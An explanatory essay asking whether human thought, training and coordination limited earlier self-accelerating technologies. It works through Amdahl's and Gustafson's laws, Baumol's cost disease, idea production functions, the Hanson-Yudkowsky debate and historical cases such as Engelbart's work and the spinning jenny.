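# Human researchers as the bottleneck in self-accelerating technologies, and whether AI removes it

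## The question, and the laws of Amdahl and Baumol

Some technologies help to make their own successors. Engineers design computers on computers, and biologists use laboratory instruments to do the science behind better instruments. None of these loops has yet become a runaway process in which each generation of tools produces the next ever faster. Economists and AI researchers disagree about why, and about whether artificial intelligence will be different. One explanation is that people are the limit, because they still had to think, spend years learning the field and work with colleagues, and none of that sped up along with the tools.

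Computing in the 1970s is a clear example, because hardware prices fell steeply while people still wrote software by hand. *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, a 1985 essay by the economist William Baumol, cites rough estimates that software and other "handicraft" work grew from perhaps 20% of computing budgets to some 80% over the decade. Suppose an organisation spent $100,000 on computing in 1970, including $20,000 on programmers, and still spent $20,000 on programmers in 1980. For their share to reach 80%, hardware spending must have fallen from $80,000 to $5,000. That sixteenfold drop would have cut the total only fourfold, to $25,000, and even free hardware could not have cut it below $20,000.

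In a feedback loop, a technology's output goes into improving that same technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that most technologies arguably have such loops, so a loop's strength matters more than its existence. In particular, it matters whether the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. A bottleneck is the input or step that limits the pace of the whole process, so that speeding up the others gains little.

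People can be a bottleneck in three ways, which have different remedies. First, the speed of thought limits any chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, so a second mathematician does not halve the time it takes to follow a proof. Second, training takes years, which limits how quickly a field can grow. A country that wants twice as many chip designers next year needed to start teaching them long ago. Third, coordination gets harder as a group grows. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and fifty people form 1,225. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, restates Frederick Brooks's 1975 lesson from software projects that adding people to a late project increases the communication overhead quadratically. More money for universities would eventually ease a shortage of trained people, but it would make coordination harder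 and would not speed up thought.

### Amdahl's law

The standard way to quantify a bottleneck comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, wrote a short paper against the trend of building large computers from many linked processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were for "data management housekeeping", and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not speed it up. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve it, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. Halving it leaves 20% of the original work sequential, which caps the speedup at five times; cutting it to a third leaves about 13%, which caps the speedup at about seven and a half. Amdahl therefore put the upper limit at five to seven times, however many processors the machine had.

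Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that goes to the part being accelerated, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and 1 − f is the share that stays as it was. The speed-up is the old total time divided by the new.

If a ten-month research project consists of six months of calculation and four months of thought, f is 0.6. Making calculation ten times faster shortens the project to 4.6 months, a speed-up of about 2.2. Making it a hundred times faster shortens the project to 4.06 months. Even infinitely fast calculation would leave the four months of thought, so faster calculation alone cannot speed up the project by more than a factor of 2.5.

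The same arithmetic makes faster thinking more valuable as machines improve. Doubling the speed of thought would at first have cut the project from ten months to eight, or by 20%. After the tenfold improvement in calculation, it would cut the project from 4.6 months to 2.6, or by about 43%. Amdahl made a related remark about his own field, that if the remaining bottlenecks were easy to remove, designers would already have removed them.

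The law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the split between them stays fixed. Real projects often break the first assumption. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the formula to AI in chip design, gives an example where generating candidate designs takes 20% of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole by only 1.235 times, against a ceiling of 1.25. But the paper adds that elapsed time in practice depends on the critical path (the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other), competition for resources and when people are free. Overlap can also reduce the gain from speeding up one step. If the six months of calculation and the four of thought ran side by side, the project would take six months, and infinitely fast calculation would make it only 1.5 times faster.

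### Gustafson's reply

The second assumption, the fixed split, drew the better-known objection. John Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. His group ran three physics programs on it, for stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. The sequential part of these programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for shares of that size, but the group reported speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016.

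What had changed was the size of the problem. Gustafson argued that people with a more powerful machine do not run the old problem and go home early. They use a finer grid or more time steps until the run again fills the time they have. Loading the program takes about as long for a large problem as for a small one, so the sequential part stays put while the parallel part grows. It is more realistic, he concluded, to hold the running time constant and ask how much more work gets done in it:

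scaled speed-up = t + (1 − t) × s

Here t is the share of the new machine's time spent on the part that does not speed up, and s is again how much faster the rest runs.

Suppose the team on the ten-month project gets a computer a hundred times faster but keeps its old schedule of four months of thought and six of calculation. The project now includes calculations that would have taken 600 months on the old equipment, for a total of 604 months, so the scaled speed-up is 60.4. Amdahl's formula with f = 600/604 also gives 60.4. The two laws are algebraically consistent, and the difference between them is whether f stays at 60% or rises to more than 99%.

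The team still finishes one project every ten months, so the benefit to research depends on how much the bigger calculation is worth. Gustafson's reply holds where a larger run of the same kind is itself the progress people want and takes no extra thought to set up or interpret. Much physical simulation is like this, though returns shrink even there, because a three-dimensional grid ten times finer in each direction has a thousand times as many cells. The reply fails where progress depends on how many separate questions people can pose and answer, or where somebody must digest each result before choosing the next experiment. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes a similar distinction, arguing that AI agents let people take on more routine problems in the same time, which increases exploitation but not exploration. The paper acknowledges that its simulations only work out the consequences of its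 assumptions. Its key assumption is that the novel part of a task stays with a human, which anyone who expects AI to substitute for researchers will reject.

### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), published in the same year as Amdahl's paper, describes how a slow activity affects an economy in which other activities speed up. In manufacturing, labour is a means to a product, and people who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into making it. In teaching or live music, the labour is nearly the product itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of human work, and audiences would object to any reduction. The players' pay still has to rise, and Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains why with the example of a string quartet, which has to raise wages to keep its cellist from leaving for a better-paid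 job.

A hypothetical economy of 100 workers illustrates the effect. Half make gadgets and half give lessons. At first, each worker produces one gadget or one lesson an hour and earns $20 an hour. Productivity in gadgets rises by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. Wages in both jobs rise at the same rate, but a lesson still takes an hour, and people keep buying one lesson for every gadget.

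| Year | Gadgets per worker-hour | Hourly wage | Cost of a gadget | Cost of a lesson | Workers giving lessons | Hourly output of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $20 | $20 | $20 | 50 | 50 |
| 35 | 2 | $40 | $20 | $40 | 67 | 67 |
| 70 | 4 | $80 | $20 | $80 | 80 | 80 |
| 105 | 8 | $160 | $20 | $160 | 89 | 89 |

Lessons become more expensive even though nobody gets worse at teaching, and teaching comes to employ most of the workforce. Growth also slows. Output rises by a third in the first 35 years, by a fifth in the next 35 and by a ninth in the 35 after that, and it can never reach twice its starting level. Nobody becomes poorer, because the amounts of gadgets and lessons people have both keep rising.

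Amdahl's formula gives the same ceiling of two for f = 0.5, because both examples hold the recipe fixed. But Amdahl's law concerns time within a single job. It involves no wages or prices, so the four months of thought in the research project do not become more expensive when the computer gets faster. Baumol's law concerns shares of cost and labour across an economy, and it works through wages. Households in that economy can also buy fewer lessons, whereas a project team cannot skip the thinking. If households kept spending half their money on each product, 50 workers would go on giving 50 lessons an hour while output of gadgets rose from 50 to 400 over the 105 years, and the slow sector's share of spending and labour would not grow.

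Baumol knew this and thought it varied by trade. Demand for higher education and retailing held up as their costs rose, so they took a growing share of resources, whereas fine hand-made pottery and the running of stately houses had become luxuries or nearly disappeared. How much cost disease slows a whole economy is therefore an empirical question. In an undated draft from 2016 or later, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi built a model in which stagnant industries do not take over the economy, and cost disease slows future growth no more than it slowed past growth.

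Baumol then applied the argument to research. In the 1985 essay he noted that some types of research, much like teaching and programming, have a core of human labour that is very hard to shrink. New knowledge raises productivity in the rest of the economy, which raises wages and therefore the relative price of research. Firms then buy less research than they otherwise would, and productivity growth slows. Baumol thought this loop might oscillate or even shut itself down. His evidence was thin. He offered a chart of American productivity growth from 1884 to 1969, which swings considerably but could do so for many reasons. Whether firms cut back on research depends, again, on demand, and in semiconductors, at least, they bought far more of it over the decades.

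### Substitutes, complements and the elasticity of substitution

Whether people cut back on an expensive input depends on what else can do its job. A substitute does another input's work, while a complement makes that input more useful. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that AI tools that search for better algorithms for computer systems can be both. The tools took over implementation and some debugging, which left researchers freer to choose problems and design systems. In one case the AI was a complement, because its insight helped people design a better algorithm of their own. It was closer to a substitute in a load-balancing problem, where it found an algorithm that beat the best existing one.

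Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which is how far users shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and laboratories respond by using 0.5% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 2% more, it is 2. An elasticity of zero means that inputs are used in fixed proportions, such as one driver per bus. When the elasticity is below one, every input is needed, and the input that does not get cheaper takes a rising share of spending, which is Baumol's disease within a single budget. When the elasticity is above one, that input's share falls.

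The number matters enormously for the question of human limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research that a group of people could do with unlimited computing power if machines can perform a share α of the tasks and the elasticity σ is below one. Relative to what the same people achieve alone, the ceiling is

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ at zero this is Amdahl's ceiling once more. The table works it out for two values of α.

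| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Ceiling when machines do 60% of tasks | Ceiling when machines do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 6.25 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 39 times | 10,000 times |

At an elasticity of one, the ceiling disappears. People who agree that 40% of research will stay human can therefore still disagree about whether AI makes research two and a half times or forty times more productive. Weak-link growth models, which treat each task as essential, assume low values of σ. The right value for research is not known. One attempt to estimate it for researchers and the computing power they use to test ideas was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

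### The idea production function

Amdahl's law, Gustafson's reply and Baumol's model all count how much work gets done, and none of them gives the amount of progress that the work yields. For that economists use an idea production function, which relates the flow of new ideas to the effort that people put in. The usual form goes back to Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the notation of Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, it is

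new ideas per year = R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. A is the stock of ideas already found, measured by the level of technology they support. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 1.4 times as many ideas, because some of them do the same work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier to find, as a better microscope does, and negative if they make new ones harder to find, perhaps because people found the easy ones first.

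A positive φ means a feedback loop exists, but not necessarily that progress accelerates. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same. When the stock of ideas has quadrupled, new ideas arrive twice as fast, but percentage growth has halved, because twice the flow is being added to four times the stock. With a constant number of researchers, percentage growth holds steady only if φ is exactly one, and it accelerates on its own only if φ is greater than one.

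For any φ below one, steady growth needs ever more research effort, which better schooling cannot supply indefinitely. Jones gives the example of researchers who all study for 20 years, with each year adding 5% to their productivity. They are much more productive than people without schooling, but always by the same factor, so the gain comes only once.

Jones's figures for computer chips show how strong one such loop has been. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, a steady 35% a year, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Jones infers a φ of about 0.8, assuming no duplication of effort (λ = 1). This means that earlier progress helped later progress considerably, but each doubling still needed about 15% more effort than the one before. Over some twenty doublings, that compounds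 to a factor of 16, close to the 18 he reports. For the American economy as a whole, he estimates φ at about −2, which means that past discoveries made new ones harder to find.

These estimates fit more than one explanation. Ideas about chips may have become harder to find because people had used up the easy ones. Or the tools may have improved very quickly while the engineers who used them thought, learned and conferred at the same pace as before. This function alone can't separate the two explanations, because R measures only the amount of research effort and φ combines every way in which past progress helped or hindered research.

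## The view that human minds were the fixed part of earlier feedback loops

An online debate in late 2008 produced the best-known statement of the idea that tools sped up while the people using them kept thinking at the same pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected that an AI able to redesign itself might improve very quickly, as the mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that one machine or small team could pull so far ahead of everyone else. Much of their disagreement was about history. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

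Yudkowsky divided the work behind any solved problem into five levels. If the problem is to build a bridge, the lowest level is the bridge. The second is knowledge, such as how gravity works, and the third is knowledge about how to find things out, such as science and mathematics. The fourth is the brain machinery that does the thinking. People cannot inspect this machinery, so they know what they are seeing without knowing how the visual cortex works. The fifth is the process that produced the machinery, which for humans is natural selection.

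In Yudkowsky's account, progress fed back only into the lower levels. Farming supported more people and freed some of them to specialise. Science changed how people looked for further knowledge. Neither changed the brain's design, because natural selection works too slowly to have altered it much in that time. One reader objected that brains do change, since blind people who learn Braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the rules by which brains learn, and that these stay the same whatever a person learns.

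He accepted that these loops had achieved something, and described progress with constant brains as exponential or slightly faster, although he was unsure whether "exponential" made sense for knowledge. His claim was about how much further gain each gain produced. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. The reaction dies away when k is 0.9994 and grows when k is 1.0006.

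For a tool, k is the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky's example was applying an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) to its own code. Suppose the compiler becomes 20% faster and can therefore find 20% more improvements in the same time. The next version is 24% faster than the original and the one after that 24.8% faster, but no version is more than 25% faster. Whenever k is below one, the total gain is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, so a k of 0.5 limits the total gain to twice the first.

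### Licklider's time log

How much a better tool can help depends on how much of the work is thinking. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that he had found no time-and-motion study of scientific work, so he tried to measure his own by logging his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. Keeping the log soon became his main activity, so he made it less detailed.

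He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, and he spent much more time finding information than digesting it. In one case he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he needed several hours of calculation to make the results comparable. He then saw the answer in a few seconds.

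By Amdahl's law, a machine that did all the preparation instantly would speed up the work by at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times. Making preparation ten times faster would speed up the work 4.3 times, and making it a hundred times faster would speed it up 6.3 times.

The 85% figure is weak evidence about researchers in general. Licklider was the only subject, he called the sampling inadequate, and he hoped his pattern of work was not typical but feared that it was. The division between preparation and thought is also uncertain, because someone had to decide whether the six experiments were worth comparing and how to compare them fairly. If a third of the preparation needed that kind of judgement, the ceiling would fall from 6.7 to about 2.3.

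The gain could also be larger. Licklider admitted that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. With a better machine he would have chosen different and perhaps more valuable problems, a benefit that the figure of 6.7 excludes. This is Gustafson's point about larger calculations, applied to one scientist's work.

Licklider expected computers to take over searching, plotting, calculating and testing hypotheses against data. People would set the goals, think of the hypotheses, judge the results and handle unforeseen situations. He conceded that machines alone would do most thinking in the distant future. He guessed that the partnership would take five years to develop and last another fifteen, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

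### Engelbart's programme

Licklider wanted computers to relieve researchers of clerical work. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, also wanted the people who built these tools to use them to build better ones. His 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out the plan and defined its aim as increasing people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems (quoted in Nielsen 2015). He wanted a whole way of working, with new concepts, notation and methods as well as electronic aids, rather than "isolated clever tricks".

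Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 demonstrated it, along with the mouse and videoconferencing, to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

Hanson used this history as a test case. He imagined a company called UberTool, which would find a set of tools that help to improve one another, keep the improvements to itself and repeat the process until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson thought that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Of the people he knew of, Engelbart had come closest to UberTool. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of his century, understood in detail what its tools would look like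 and led a skilled team for years. Yet the tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small group of AIs to do better.

His own explanation was that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart do much better.

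Yudkowsky had a different explanation. Engelbart could make it easier to cut and paste text, but he could not help with the mental work of producing good sentences and arguments, which is hidden even from the writer. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of writing is struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would shrink to 2%. The feedback loop depended on the part of that improvement that made people better at inventing further tools, which was smaller still.

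Yudkowsky also pointed out that a small team depends on progress made elsewhere. If it produces 1% of the technology it uses, raising its productivity by 50% adds only 0.5% to the progress available to it. The computer mouse eventually spread across the world, but as part of ordinary economic growth.

Yudkowsky made up these percentages as illustrations. Hanson questioned one of them, asking whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant gain was the part people could reinvest in better tools, and that office work was a poor guide to it. The distinction is fair, but neither had measured the reinvested part.

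The Engelbart case fits both Yudkowsky's explanation, that progress was limited by what each mind could do, and Hanson's, that it was limited by the number of people making the small discoveries the tools needed. Funding may also have been a limit, since a team that loses its money stops improving its tools for reasons that have little to do with its members' mental abilities.

### A thought experiment about chip engineers

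Yudkowsky proposed a sharper test in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from December 2008. Readers had told him that computers already helped to design computers, and that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) was therefore a product of the loop. He asked what would happen if engineers at the chip maker Intel could use only computers from 1998, and what would happen if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the speed but none of the knowledge behind it.

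Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change only from 18 months to 19 in the first case and 17 in the second. If computing power determined the rate of progress, progress should slow drastically in the first case and speed up drastically in the second. He also considered a scenario in which the engineers' own minds ran on the chips they designed. The first doubling would then take 18 months, the next nine and the one after that four and a half. He called this scenario unrealistic, and used it only to show how much stronger a loop becomes when it speeds up the researchers themselves.

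Yudkowsky also said he had never worked at Intel and would accept correction. One commenter objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998, and that better simulation had made each new manufacturing process possible. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines at little extra cost. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Nobody in the exchange supplied figures from a chip company.

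An input can be essential without limiting how fast work proceeds. Engineers could not design chips the way they do without computers, but a team with plenty of computing power may gain little from more. So Yudkowsky's guess is plausible even if his critics were right about how heavily engineers depend on simulation.

But the experiment would not show that human thought was the bottleneck. If faster computers made little difference, the factories might equally be the cause. Another commenter thought the hard part was getting circuits with ever smaller features to work reliably, which is a manufacturing problem. Yudkowsky himself compared Intel's spending on computers with its spending on both salaries and fabrication plants, though only the salaries pay for human thought.

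### Kremer's population model

The loops that Yudkowsky described could speed up even if brains stayed the same, because the number of brains could grow. *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), models this possibility. In the model, each person is equally likely to have an idea whatever the population size, and anyone can use that idea, so more people means faster technical progress. Better technology produces more food, and for most of history population grew until it had used up the extra food, and the larger population then had more ideas.

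In its simplest form, this makes the growth rate of population proportional to its size:

growth in population per year = c × P²

P is the number of people and c is a constant. One factor of P appears because more people have more children, as in ordinary exponential growth, and the other because more people have more ideas.

Suppose a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it grows by 0.1% a year at 100 million, it grows by 0.2% a year at 200 million and 0.4% at 400 million. The first doubling takes 500 years, the second 250 and the third 125. If nothing interfered, the population would become infinite after 1,000 years. A feedback loop can therefore accelerate even if the quality of the minds in it stays constant.

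Each turn of this loop includes raising and educating a person. If every couple raised four children who had families of their own, the population would double about once a generation, or every 25 to 30 years. Better ploughs help feed those children but don't make them grow up faster. As countries became richer, people also began to have fewer children, which weakened the link from technology to population. Growth in the world's population slowed after the 1960s even though technology kept improving. Kremer's model allows for this by having population growth rise with income in poor societies and fall with it in rich ones.

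Kremer tested the link between population and technology on places that had lost contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World from the Americas, and mainland Australia from Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If larger populations produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster on the larger land masses.

By about 1500, when European voyages began to reconnect long-separated regions, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had cities and farming. Mainland Australians lived mainly by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked many of the tools that mainlanders used. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

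The pattern rests on five places that differed in more than population. The Old World had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain both its larger population and much of its technology. The comparison also covers only the number of minds. It supports the view that people were an important input to progress, but it doesn't test the basic model's assumption that each person contributes at a constant rate.

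### Whether people improved as well

The main objection to this view is that people did get better at research. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Tim Tyler argued that culture educates human intelligence and machines augment it, and that the improvements build up with each round. Hanson argued more generally that new kinds of growth had opened up further kinds before, so it was an open question how different a self-improving AI would be.

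Schooling, larger markets and better organisation all fit this description. A physics graduate can start from results that took earlier physicists lifetimes to find. A large market for chips lets an engineer spend a whole career on memory circuits. An industrial laboratory lets a chemist hand a problem to a statistician. Each of these raised what a person could contribute to the next round of tools without changing the design of the brain.

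Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He counted science and professional specialisation as discoveries about how to discover, and thought they had changed the rate of progress. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the human part of a loop. That part stayed the same if it includes only the brain's learning machinery, but improved a great deal if it also includes a person's training and colleagues.

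A defender of the view can reply that these improvements were slow compared with those in tools. In Jones's example, 20 years of schooling make a researcher about 2.7 times as productive. Chip engineers increased the number of transistors on a chip by the same factor in little more than three years and kept up that pace for four decades.

The reply is persuasive for schooling, which gives only a one-off gain. It is less persuasive for markets and organisation, where no one has identified a comparable limit. Transistor counts also overstate how much tools have improved, since a chip with a thousand times as many transistors does not make its user a thousand times as productive.

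### What the view predicts

An input can stay fixed without being a bottleneck. Chip engineers' eyesight, for example, did not improve between 1971 and 2010, but no one thinks it limited the pace of Moore's law. The view therefore needs evidence that human thought, training or coordination held back the rest of the process.

If human minds were the fixed part of earlier feedback loops, each improvement in tools should have brought a smaller gain, while people's share of the time and cost rose. In chip design, engineers' hours should have taken a growing share of development budgets as software took over the routine steps, and giving each engineer more computing power should have done little to shorten a project. In cotton spinning, there should have been periods when mill owners had the money, cotton and customers for a better machine, but nobody had worked out how to build one.

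Changes in research budgets provide another test. If trained people were scarce, a sudden increase in funding should first have led employers to compete for the same staff and raise their pay. Progress should have sped up only later, once new students had finished training. If equipment was scarce instead, progress should have sped up as soon as new equipment arrived, with the same people using it.

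The view would be weaker if earlier loops spent much of their time waiting for something other than human thought. A chemist who designs a drug in a week and then waits years for the results of patient trials would gain almost nothing from thinking faster, and neither would an engineer with a finished design and no factory able to make it. Different loops may also have had different limits. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a blog post predicting that AI's own loop will level off, human intelligence limits teaching, whereas the manufacturing process limits chips.

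## The view that capital, materials and demand set the pace

According to a rival view, new machines arrived when customers wanted them, investors would pay to develop them, and workshops had the materials and equipment to make them. On this view, people who could think of the next machine were rarely scarce, so faster thinking would have changed the history of technology very little.

### Patents and customers

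The best-known evidence that inventors respond to demand comes from counts of American patents. *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (Schmookler, 1962) reports on a project covering many industries from 1836 to 1957, and concentrates on railways, farming, paper making and petroleum refining. Schmookler assigned each invention to the industry that would use it, so a new coupling for railway wagons counted as a railway invention regardless of the science behind it. He then compared each industry's patents with its investment.

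In the 1966 book that completed the project, Schmookler found that patents on railway equipment rose and fell with the railways' spending on equipment, and that spending usually changed direction first. If new discoveries had driven the spending, patents should have risen first, and spending should have followed as railways bought the new devices. The number of equipment inventions made for an industry was also roughly proportional to how much that industry invested. Even an ancient product could attract inventors while its market grew. American patents on horseshoes increased in the late nineteenth century and fell after motor vehicles began to replace horses.

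Scherer later repeated Schmookler's comparison across industries in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, using patents from 443 American companies. He found correlations that were lower than Schmookler's but still substantial.

These results are better evidence of which fields inventors worked in than of how much they could invent in total. Suppose a country has 1,000 inventors and a railway boom draws 200 of them away from canals. Railway patents will closely follow railway spending, even though the number of inventors still limits total invention. To show that inventors were plentiful, one would need to find that total invention rose with total demand without any increase in the number of inventors.

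Demand is also a poor guide to timing. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979), the economists Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed studies that had found demand to be the main influence on innovation. They objected that many of these studies counted almost any human need as demand. Every successful invention meets some need, and a need that has existed for centuries cannot explain why the invention came in one decade rather than another. Patients always wanted to survive surgery, but surgeons had little reason to sterilise their instruments until they knew about germs. Inventions needed a technical opportunity as well as demand, and that opportunity often came from earlier research.

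### What a spinning jenny was worth

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that developing machines to replace workers was profitable in eighteenth-century Britain because labour was expensive while energy and capital were cheap, and that the same machines would have lost money elsewhere. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, Allen (2007) tested the part about labour and capital on the spinning jenny, a hand-operated machine that let one person spin many threads at once.

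James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny in Lancashire in the 1760s, was an illiterate hand-loom weaver. Allen thinks the idea was ordinary and notes reports of earlier spinning machines in Norwich and of one for hemp in thirteenth-century China. The hard part was getting the dimensions, linkages and sequence of movements right. That took Hargreaves about three years, with support from a local merchant, and Allen doubts that it cost more than £500. By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies. France had only about 900 in 1790, although its government had obtained one from Lancashire in 1771 and promoted it.

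Allen's calculation concerns a woman who spins at home for the equivalent of 100 full days a year. A jenny with 24 spindles triples her output per hour, so she can produce the same yarn in 33 days and save 67. The machine lasts ten years, and yearly maintenance costs a tenth of its price. The rate of return, r, is the interest rate at which the savings just repay the purchase:

price of jenny = sum over ten years of (wages saved − maintenance) / (1 + r)^t

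where t is the number of years since the purchase. The table works through his central case, and its last row shows the effect of a different assumption about her working time.

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 70 shillings | 140 livres |
| Wages saved per year | 34.7 shillings | 30 livres |
| Maintenance per year | 7 shillings | 14 livres |
| Net saving per year | 27.7 shillings | 16 livres |
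| Annual return | 38% | 2.5% |
| Annual return if she still works 100 days | 138.8% | 53.5% |

Allen estimated that an English spinner would recover the price of a jenny in about two and a half years, while a French spinner would need almost nine years of the machine's ten-year life. Other investments returned about 15%. When he varied the productivity gain and the working time, the jenny returned at least 15% in eight of nine combinations in England, but in only one in France. He estimated a return of −5.2% in India, using an inferred price for the jenny there. He concluded that nobody in France or India had reason to spend even £500 on inventing the machine.

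The last row comes from *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, 2011). They pointed out that Allen's spinner buys an expensive machine and leaves it idle for most of her former working time. If she keeps working 100 days, she produces three times as much yarn, and the jenny is profitable in both countries. Allen replied in *The Spinning Jenny* (2011) that profitability was still much higher in England. But an investment returning 53.5% should have attracted French buyers too. The critics' figure assumes, though, that spinners could sell three times as much yarn at the old price, which is more plausible for one early buyer than for a whole country of buyers.

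Historians disagree about how much the spinners earned. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, added more than 1,500 observations to their earlier records of British hand spinners and found that spinners earned little even compared with other working women. They also argued that the payment per pound of yarn mattered more to merchants than a spinner's daily earnings, because merchants paid by the pound. In their data, neither measure changed in a way that could explain the jenny's invention. Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that their data had little value for understanding the incentive to mechanise, and offered new evidence for his own figures.

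Allen's strongest evidence is that British spinners adopted the jenny while French spinners ignored it, although both had access to it. Lack of the idea cannot explain that difference, but it is less certain how much of it prices explain. The case also tests only part of his general argument, because the jenny was turned by hand and did not need cheap coal.

### Mechanics as well as inventors

Joel Mokyr and other historians put more weight on the people who could build and repair machines. In *Precocious Albion*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda argue that Britain's high wages reflected better-fed and better-trained workers. If a British worker earned 50% more than a French one and produced 50% more, labour cost the same per unit of output in both countries. High wages would then be a sign of the skills that helped Britain mechanise, not a reason to replace workers with machines.

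A carpenter could build a spinning jenny, but later textile machines needed metal rollers, spindles and gears that fit together precisely. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken so many clock and instrument makers from London that ordinary businesses could hardly find any.

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) tested the importance of such skills by trying to explain the share of men who worked in textiles in each of England's 41 counties in 1831. No census recorded occupations when the industry began to mechanise, so they used the 1851 census to count men in their sixties who worked as mechanics or toolmakers, by county of birth. They reasoned that most of these men had begun apprenticeships in the late 1790s. Their other main measures were farm labourers' wages in the 1760s and access to large markets.

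Together with latitude, these measures explained about 70% of the variation between counties. Other things being equal, a county with 10% more mechanics had a textile share about 20% higher, and one with 10% higher wages had a share roughly 45% lower. Distance to coal, literacy and the number of local banks explained little of the variation.

Textile mills may have attracted or trained the mechanics, because men in their sixties in 1851 turned 14 between about 1795 and 1805, three decades or more after Hargreaves built his jenny. *The Last Crusade*, an essay critical of the study, also notes how indirectly the study measures skill. Kelly and colleagues tried to account for the mills' possible influence by using the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which should depend less on later mills. Low fees suggest that many masters were competing for pupils. Using the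 fees raised the estimated effect of skill by about half but made it much less precise. *The Wheels of Change* (2022), which examines the role of millwrights, uses a better-timed measure, the apprentices that masters took on in 1710–50.

The low-wage result counts against the idea that expensive labour determined where in England mills grew. It is weaker evidence against Allen's comparison of countries, because an English mill owner could choose a low-wage county and still pay more than a French employer. The location of factories also does not show where or why people invented the machines.

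If the skill result holds, people were a bottleneck, but more as skilled workers than as inventors. The limit was how long it took to train workers, and neither cheap capital nor faster thinking by inventors like Hargreaves could have shortened that much.

### Inventions that several people made

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 article by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that the timing of inventions depends on the stock of existing knowledge and devices that inventors can combine, because human ability changes too little between generations to explain it. Yudkowsky's later argument also assumes that human brains stayed constant, but he argues that this held progress back.

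The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent rediscovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries credited to one scientist would have been made by several if rivals had not stopped when they saw the result in print. He still thought exceptional scientists mattered. Other scientists independently made at least 32 of the discoveries that the physicist Lord Kelvin made, so they could have replaced him, but it would have taken many of them.

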